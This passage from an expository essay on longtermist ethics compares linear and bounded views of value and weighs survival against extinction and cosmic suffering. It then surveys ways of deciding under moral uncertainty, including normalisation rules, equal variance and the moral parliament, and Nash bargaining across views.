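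which means that p must be below about 1 in 10^22. Nobody can be that sure of avoiding such a hell. *Beyond Existential Risk* itself expects that a few people in the future might try to maximise the bad. On this view, it says, promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. The paper presents this as a problem for the view, not as advice, and someone who ranked extinction above survival could still think it wrong to kill anybody.

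The next table shows how likely a hell must be for survival to be worse than extinction, if survival otherwise leads to the best feasible future.

| Size of the hell | Ceiling, no floor | Ceiling and equal floor | Linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 50% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 star systems | 0.1% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| The Milky Way | 2 × 10^-12 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| All accessible star systems | 10^-22 | 50% | 50% |

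A ceiling on value produces the extreme result when there is no floor, but not when there is an equal floor. However, an equal floor implies that a hell across the whole cosmos is hardly worse than one that covers 1,000 star systems. MacAskill and finm present this as a dilemma for any view with a ceiling, which must either imply implausible things about terrible futures or strongly favour extinction. A floor 100 times as deep as the ceiling is high would be a compromise, but its threshold for the largest hells would be about 1%, which many people would still consider far too low.

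Two common intuitions are that a much larger utopia would be only a little better and that a much larger hell would be much worse. The argument shows that together they lead to a conclusion that few people who share them would accept, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

The linear view has a higher threshold only because it counts vast good futures as much as vast bad ones. If the best achievable future were a single Common-sense utopia, a linear valuer would also need the chance of a cosmic hell to be below 1 in 10^22. If the worst use of resources were 100 times as bad as the best use is good, the bottom right figure in the table would fall from 50% to about 1%. A linear valuer who favours survival must therefore believe that vast good futures are sufficiently more likely than vast bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives some support for this belief by predicting that far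 more people will aim for the good than for the bad.

Ignoring tiny probabilities would block the argument if the probability were 1 in 10^22, but it would not help much if the chance of a hell the size of the Milky Way were one in a thousand. The argument might also fail because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill mention, an alien civilisation might settle our part of the cosmos if humanity died out, and be even more likely to create a hell there. Extinction would then not prevent the suffering.

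### Leaving the cosmos empty

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if there is no limit to how bad things can be, progressively lowering the limit on how good they can be leads towards negative utilitarianism, the strictest of these views, on which only suffering counts. On that view, an empty galaxy is as good as a perfectly happy one, so a civilisation that left 20 billion galaxies unused would lose nothing. The scale from 0 to 1 no longer works, because no future can be better than extinction.

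Less strict views give happiness some weight. Suppose value is linear but each unit of bad counts 1,000 times as much as a unit of good. Settling a galaxy then makes the world better only if less than about 0.1% of its resources go to bads. A civilisation that could reliably stay below that limit would still have reason to settle every galaxy.

Some environmentalists want a cosmic nature reserve, which might also be the only good outcome from some suffering-focused perspectives. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock might see the reserve as the loss of most possible value.

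If people stay out of a galaxy, another civilisation may eventually settle it. If that civilisation would cause great suffering there, people whose main concern is suffering would have a reason to claim the galaxy first, even if they had no other use for it.

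## How to decide when unsure which view is right

The objections to linear and levelling-off views are serious enough that a careful person may not be sure of either. It seems natural to treat this moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, by working out how good a future is on each view and averaging the results, weighted by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in each view.

Suppose someone has equal credence in a linear view and in a bounded view with a half-way point of one star system. Common-sense utopia is worth 10^-22 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so its average is 0.25. The average for the Milky Way civilisation is about 0.5. These averages assume that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount on both views, but neither view supports that assumption.

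### Why the average depends on the units

A moral view that fits the scale from 0 to 1 determines how the gaps in value between futures compare with each other, but not how they compare with the gaps on another view. Multiplying all the linear view's numbers by a million would not change how it ranks any gambles, but would make it count a million times as much in the average.

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) illustrates the problem with two populations. One has 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each, and the other has 16 people with a wellbeing of 25 each. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. With equal credence in both views, its expected value is higher by 87.5. But it is just as legitimate to multiply the average view's numbers by a million, and then the smaller population's expected value is higher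 by about 12.5 million.

Averaging therefore needs a normalisation, a rule for putting the views on a common scale. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think most pairs of moral theories have no correct normalisation.

Acting on whichever view has the highest credence would avoid the problem, but Greaves and Ord point out that the result then depends on how one counts views. Suppose someone has a credence of 40% in a linear view and 30% in each of two bounded views whose ceilings differ slightly. Under this rule, they should follow the linear view and give up a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a 1 in 10^21 chance of an ideal cosmos, despite being 60% sure that this is a terrible choice. If the two bounded views are counted as one, that view has the highest credence and the decision is reversed.

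### Three views and five rules

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. The numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

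If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every view, the average value of Common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

A guarantee of the utopia is then as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give 54%.) Replacing 0.0001 with the 10^-22 used elsewhere would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the average comes from the two bounded views.

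This rule makes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same size on every view. Other rules equalise something else:

- Best-to-worst: the gap between the best and worst feasible futures is the same on every view.
- Worst-to-extinction: the gap between the worst feasible future and extinction is the same.
- Equal variance: the values of possible futures, weighted by their probability, are equally spread out on every view.
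- Pairwise comparison: each pair of views is matched on whatever the two have in common.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's pairwise comparison starts with the linear view and the view bounded only above. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on either view, so the worst feasible future should be equally bad on both. The two bounded views have the same ceiling, so the best feasible future should be equally good on both. These two steps make the best feasible future worth 1 on each bounded view and 10,000 on the linear view. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the bounded views, so the linear and bounded values are close for this small future but far apart for the vast one.

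Moorhouse and MacAskill test the rules on a choice between two options.

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

In the next table, the near-best future counts as the best feasible one and the dystopia as the worst. Each figure is a fraction of the combined value of the best feasible future.

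| Rule | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-to-extinction | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Best-to-worst | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Worst-to-extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Equal variance, if all four outcomes are equally likely | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise found that the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction under best-to-extinction, but much better than the safety option under pairwise comparison. Under equal variance and their own assumptions, the two options are almost equal, with safety slightly ahead.

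The equal-variance result is sensitive to how likely the extreme futures are. If the best and worst futures each have a 1% chance and the rest is split evenly between extinction and Common-sense utopia, the utopia's value falls from 0.38 to 0.20. If the best and worst futures each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, it falls to 0.03. On the linear view, extinction and the utopia have nearly equal value, so the variance is small when extreme futures are unlikely. Equalising the variance then means multiplying the linear view's values by a large number.

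The figure of −333 comes almost entirely from the view with a ceiling and no comparable floor. Under best-to-extinction, a credence of about 1 in 5,000 in that view is enough to make the safety-focused option better, if the remaining credence is split equally between the other two. So a rule that seems to treat the views equally can still let one of them determine which option is better.

### Agreeing about small things

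It may seem more sensible to match views on the value of something familiar. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a rule under which all views agree on the difference in value between two specified outcomes, such as the actual world and an otherwise identical world in which someone stubs a toe today. A person unsure about the value of distant galaxies might similarly assume that the views agree on the value of one extra happy life.

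Take the linear view and the bounded function R/(R + 1), where R is the number of star systems that a civilisation uses well. When R is far below 1, the bounded function is almost equal to R. The two views therefore agree about small goods if the linear value of R star systems is also R. With a credence p in the linear view, the combined value is

V(R) = p × R + (1 − p) × R/(R + 1)

This has almost the same form as the earlier function for someone who values both kinds of good. When p is 1%, the value of both small futures is again near zero.

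If p is only one in a billion, an ideal cosmos is still worth 10^13. A gamble with a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos and a 99.9% chance of extinction is worth 20 billion times as much as a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. The person would refuse this gamble only if they were more than 99.99999999999999999% sure of the bounded view.

Best-to-extinction also gives a single good the same value under both views, but that good is the size of the accessible universe. The table below shows what happens as the size of the good changes, with equal credence in the two views.

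| Good on which the views agree | Common-sense utopia | Milky Way civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One extra happy life | 1.5 × 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| One star system used well | 2 × 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| One galaxy used well | 2.5 × 10^-11 | 10^-10 |
| All accessible star systems used well | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A hundred times as many | 0.495 | 0.99 |

Both small futures are near zero even if the views agree about a whole galaxy. They do well only if the views agree about something nearly as large as the accessible universe, or larger.

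The same thing happens when the choice is between the total view and the average view. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that if the two views agree about worlds with one person, the total view determines almost every real decision about population, even for someone who thinks the average view is far more likely. If the views agree instead about worlds with 10^100 people, the average view determines almost every decision.

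### Learning that the universe is larger

Best-to-extinction has the strange consequence that using one star system well becomes worth far less on the linear view when people discover that they can affect more of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose it had seemed to contain 10^13 star systems and turned out to contain 10^22. On the linear view, the value of using one of them well would fall from 10^-13 to 10^-22. On the bounded view, it would stay at about 0.5.

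Someone deciding about a project of known size, such as one new settlement, would therefore have to give the linear view a billionth of its former weight, even though no argument for or against it had changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. They make the same objection to best-to-worst and worst-to-extinction, because those rules also depend on how large the best or worst feasible future is.

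Matching the views on small goods avoids this problem. The discovery then does not affect decisions about small projects, and it raises the stakes on the linear view only in decisions about the newly discovered galaxies.

But if we match views on the value of small goods, a view that rates something as enormously important can dominate a person's decisions even when they think it is very unlikely to be right. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the two views are matched on the value of saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

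Linear valuers would face the same difficulty. Suppose a third view makes value grow with the square of resources and agrees with the linear view about one star system. An ideal cosmos is worth 10^22 on the linear view and 10^44 on the third. At that scale, the third view would outweigh the linear view with any credence above 10^-22. Even if such views are very implausible, it is hard to justify a credence that low. Anyone who uses this rule to argue that linear views should prevail over bounded ones therefore has to explain why more extreme views should not prevail over linear ones.

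### Giving each view an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose that if a person has equal credence in two views, those views should have equal influence on the person's decisions. They call this the principle of equal say, and argue that equal variance satisfies it best.

Their argument against best-to-worst concerns Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony, and has a 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. Best-to-worst makes lying as bad on the second view as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the first. Under best-to-worst, she should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in the second view were only 0.000001%.

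Equal variance takes account of all the options, so a view that puts almost everything into two categories gets less weight. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give two formal arguments for it:

- A view that rates all options equally has no influence. If each view is a point in a space with one dimension for each option, its influence is its distance from the nearest view of that kind. Ordinary geometric distance is proportional to the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so equal influence means equal variance.
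- Slightly raising a person's credence in a view should improve the expected result, judged by that view, by the same amount whichever view it is. Only equal variance achieves this if the same scale is used to make the decision and to measure the improvement.

The first argument depends on how we measure distance. One alternative measure supports equalising the best-to-worst range, and another supports equalising the average distance from the middle option.

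The variance also depends on which options a person might face and how likely each one is. If people equalised it separately in each decision, they could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors instead use all the decisions someone might face, weighted by that person's fundamental prior, the credences they would have before seeing any evidence. This prior doesn't change when astronomers discover more galaxies, so the rule avoids the objection about a larger universe. But hardly anyone could say what their fundamental prior is, and the verdict on Common-sense utopia can vary more than tenfold with the probabilities of extreme futures.

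Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree about whether equal say bears on how moral theories really compare. One of their collaborators wrote in the online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled rule had "in a certain sense" failed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill draw only tentative conclusions. They prefer equal variance among the statistical rules and pairwise comparison among the others. Both rules make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones, so linear views should count for more when every option is better than extinction. Similarly, under every rule that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers, the best outcome is no better on a view with a reasonably low ceiling than on an unbounded one.

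### When the total view takes over

Greaves and Ord examined what averaging implies for someone who is unsure about population ethics. They compared the total view with the average view, Hurka's compromises, and views that count only people who already exist or will exist whatever happens. They then asked what happens in three cases as the number of people involved grows:

- adding one person whose life is good but below average
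- a policy that helps people alive now but risks extinction
- a sacrifice by people alive now to settle other planets

In every case, the total view's recommendation wins once the population is large enough, even if the person has only a tiny, nonzero credence in that view. In the first case, the added person has the same value on the total view however large the population is, while the stakes on the other views shrink towards zero. In the second and third cases, the stakes on the total view keep growing with the number of future people, while the objections on the other views stay below a fixed limit.

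The first case is awkward for people attracted to levelling-off views. When the population is large, Hurka's compromise is closer to the average view, but someone who averages the total and average views follows the total view.

Greaves and Ord also calculated whether real populations are large enough. In their settlement example, people sacrifice 10% of their quality of life for a century. In return, humanity settles 100,000 planets for 200,000 years, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Measured in centuries of life on Earth, the gain is

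100,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10 million

and the cost is 0.1. If the views agree about the value of improving an existing person's life, settlement is better as long as the person's credence in the total view is more than about one hundred-millionth of their credence in a view that counts only existing people. This example uses a tiny part of one galaxy.

The case for avoiding extinction is less one-sided. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity would last a million years if it avoided early extinction, with seven billion people each century, and that present people could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. The sacrifice is worth making if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the rival view.

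Both calculations compare the views by assuming they agree on the value of a familiar good. Greaves and Ord found that under other rules, such as equal variance, the total view determines the decision only for some versions of those rules and in more complicated circumstances.

Credence in critical-level views can also change the result. Averaging several of them is equivalent to holding a single view with their average critical level, weighted by credence. For example, a 40% credence in the total view and a 10% credence in a critical level of 50 are together equivalent to a 50% credence in a critical level of 10. If people in distant galaxies would have lives below the average critical level, averaging would count strongly against settling those galaxies.

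Some people will take these results as a reason to reject averaging, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them, since averaging also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. But they distinguish settlement and extinction from cases where a minuscule probability of an enormous prize determines what to do. They think an honest inquirer should give at least about 1% credence to the total view or something like it, which makes following it more like insuring a house. This is a good reply to the charge of fanaticism, but it does not show that the views should agree about small goods.

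### A parliament of views

Bostrom (2009) suggested a different approach, which he and Ord had developed as a metaphor and did not think was exactly right. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote to get the best result by the standards of their own view. They need to know how their view ranks the options, but not how its units of value compare with another view's.

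*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends proportional chances voting, under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A minority therefore always has some influence, and delegates can gain by agreeing on a compromise before the vote.

If a parliament of linear and bounded delegates could also use the other galaxies well without giving anything up, it would choose a larger future that included Common-sense utopia or the Milky Way civilisation over either of these small futures alone. Both groups think more good is better, even if the bounded delegates think it is only slightly better.

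The groups disagree when expansion is risky. Suppose half the delegates think value is linear in resources, and the options are a guaranteed Milky Way civilisation and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos and extinction otherwise. Without a deal, each option has a 50% chance of winning. Both groups would do better with a plan that kept the Milky Way safe and gave more than a 0.05% chance of using the rest of the cosmos. The same applies if the guaranteed future is Common-sense utopia.

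If no such plan exists, the method looks less attractive. With 1% of the delegates, the linear side would have a 1% chance of getting its gamble, so humanity would face almost a 1% risk of extinction. Best-to-extinction would rule out the gamble, while matching the views on small goods would require it.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the theory of bargaining to make the idea more precise. A standard solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, compares each side's result with what it would get if talks failed. For two views, it chooses the agreement that maximises

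(gain on view 1)^p × (gain on view 2)^(1−p)

where p is the credence in view 1. Multiplying all of one view's numbers by a million multiplies this product by the same amount for every possible agreement, so it does not change which agreement is best.

Suppose the two sides are dividing the accessible star systems, each thinks the other's use of them is worthless, and neither gets anything if talks fail. The bounded view again has a half-way point of one star system. With equal credence in the two views, the Nash solution gives the bounded side about 10^11 star systems, a fifth of the Milky Way, and the linear side everything else. Even with 99% credence in the bounded view, its side gets only about two galaxies out of 20 billion, because extra galaxies would hardly improve its result while each one matters to the linear side.

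A simpler method gives each view a budget of resources proportional to the person's credence in it. With 1% credence in the linear view, its supporters would get 200 million galaxies and supporters of the bounded view would get 19.8 billion. The bounded side could have a Common-sense utopia, or fill the Milky Way, and would have almost no use for its remaining galaxies. The two sides could trade, as people with different values can, but only if the linear side had something to offer in return. A budget also helps little with a choice that can't be divided, such as whether to risk extinction.

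These methods avoid choosing a common scale, but they require other choices that matter just as much, such as what each side gets if talks fail. The bounded side ends up with two galaxies if failed talks leave both sides with nothing. If each side kept its budget instead, the bounded side would have 19.8 billion galaxies, or 99% of the accessible universe, and no reason to give any up for free, because each one still adds a tiny amount of value.
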